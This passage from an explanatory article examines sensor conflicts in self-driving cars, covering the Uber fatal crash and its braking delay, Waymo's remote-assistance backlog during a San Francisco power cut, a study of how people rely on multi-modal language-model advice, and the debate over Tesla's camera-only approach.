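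A check over time could have treated the changing labels as a sign that the classification was unreliable, and predicted her path from the sequence of positions instead. There was enough time to do this, because the label had already changed many times before the car had to start braking. Uber limited both how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, stopping from 20 metres per second takes about 42 metres, so the car had to start braking just over two seconds before impact.

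Uber's concern about false alarms made the outcome worse. To prevent extreme manoeuvres for hazards that didn't exist, Uber had added a one-second delay before emergency braking. During that second, the software verified the hazard or the operator took over. The delay began 1.2 seconds before impact. When it ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown.

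Uber later removed the delay and made the software keep an object's previous positions when its label changed. The company reported no increase in false alarms, though it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

Unnecessary stops can still be dangerous. The NTSB lists 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The report doesn't say how many followed unnecessary braking.

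### Asking a person

Uber's fallback was the person in the driver's seat, who was looking down from about six seconds to one second before impact. Phone records showed she was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also described her distraction as a typical effect of relying on automation. This effect makes a person a poor backup when an alarm leaves only a second or two to react.

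Remote help avoids some of this problem if the car can wait safely, but many cars may need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops and sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights on the Saturday, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and added to congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) describes cars that froze and caused traffic jams. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society reports that some stopped robotaxis blocked others.

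A citywide power cut caused these requests, not conflicting sensors, but fog or a software fault could produce a similar surge. Suppose a team can answer 100 requests a minute and receives 150 a minute for ten minutes. By the end, 500 requests are waiting, and a new one will take five minutes to reach a person.

Even a person with plenty of time may not use the information well. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The model had assessed each car from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone and from both together.

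All participants saw the combined advice. Half also saw the separate assessments, and half of each group received written explanations. The separate assessments agreed on half the listings. The researchers chose the listings so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, which meant that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct.

| Separate assessments | Shown to participants? | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
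|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | No | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed | Yes | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed | No | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagreed | Yes | 69.4% | 46.7% |

People followed the advice more often when they saw that the assessments agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong, but seeing a disagreement changed almost nothing. The share of correct final decisions, the researchers' measure of appropriate reliance, rose by 2.2 percentage points when participants saw the separate assessments. This increase was not statistically significant, and it came from people following advice that was usually right, not from getting better at spotting mistakes. Even the best group, which also received explanations, was right only 66.9% of the time, compared with 75% if they had always followed the advice.

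In many real systems, disagreement does predict errors, and people might learn to use it if they could see how their decisions turned out. The participants received no such feedback, and their task of pricing cars is very different from helping a car that has stopped in traffic. Still, the result is a reason not to reassure a remote operator that the camera and lidar agree, since this could make a mistake shared by both harder to catch. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate outputs only when they conflict and explaining what the conflict means for reliability, but they have not tested this.

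### Do extra sensors make a car less safe?

Some developers would rather avoid conflicts between sensors. In August 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention", according to Stocktwits. He argued that ambiguity about which sensor to trust when they disagree increases risk. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, although its engineers had tried to persuade Musk to keep it, according to Electrek (2025).

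This argument is partly right. SparseFusion performed worse without lidar than a detector that had never used it. Uber's software also conflicted with the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking, which it switched off while driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between the systems' commands. After the crash, engineers fixed both problems by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and setting which system had priority in different situations. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

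But removing a sensor removes the conflict without removing the error. If a camera misses a pedestrian whom lidar would have detected, a camera-only car detects no conflict and keeps driving. Using only cameras amounts to answering Musk's question with the rule that the camera always wins. Developers could use the same rule in a car with several sensors, so the extra sensors are harmful only if the developers choose a worse rule or if the sensors interfere with one another.

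Supporters of using several types of sensor disagree about what the extra ones are for. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, describes cameras, lidar and radar as complementary and "not backups to each other", according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. He says they produce a much better view together than any one of them does alone. He expects camera-only systems to improve quickly at first, then level off before they are safe enough to drive without a person. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes a design in which the cameras build one complete model of the surroundings, and radar and lidar build another. This design is better suited to consistency checks because both models describe the same objects. Both companies are defending products they have already chosen to build.

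Musk also claimed that sensor contention was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways. Newscontroller's *Waymo is proving Elon Musk wrong* (2025) reports that three months later, Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to some users. The cars had five lidars, six radars and 29 cameras, so combining these sensors doesn't make freeway driving impossible. The launch alone doesn't show how safe the rides are.

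Crash records can't settle the dispute either. Electrek (2026) puts the crash rate of Tesla's camera-only robotaxis at about three times that of human drivers, even with a safety monitor on board, and describes Waymo's results as far better. But the two fleets also differ in software, maps, training data and routes, and Tesla has much less driverless experience, a point Google's Jeff Dean makes in Electrek's *Elon Musk delusionally claims Waymo ‘never had a chance’ against Tesla* (2025). Crash rates also don't show whether a conflict between sensors caused a crash or prevented one.

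Tests within one network isolate each sensor's contribution better. MoME's precision was 42.5 with cameras alone, 63.6 with lidar alone and 71.2 with both, so adding either sensor to the other improved the result. This is good evidence that combining sensors can improve average detection, but MoME was designed for both, and a system built around cameras might do better than MoME did with cameras alone. To measure the effect on safety, developers could run a strong camera-only system in the background on cars with several sensors. They could record every disagreement between it and the car's own system that would have changed the car's movement, then check which was right.
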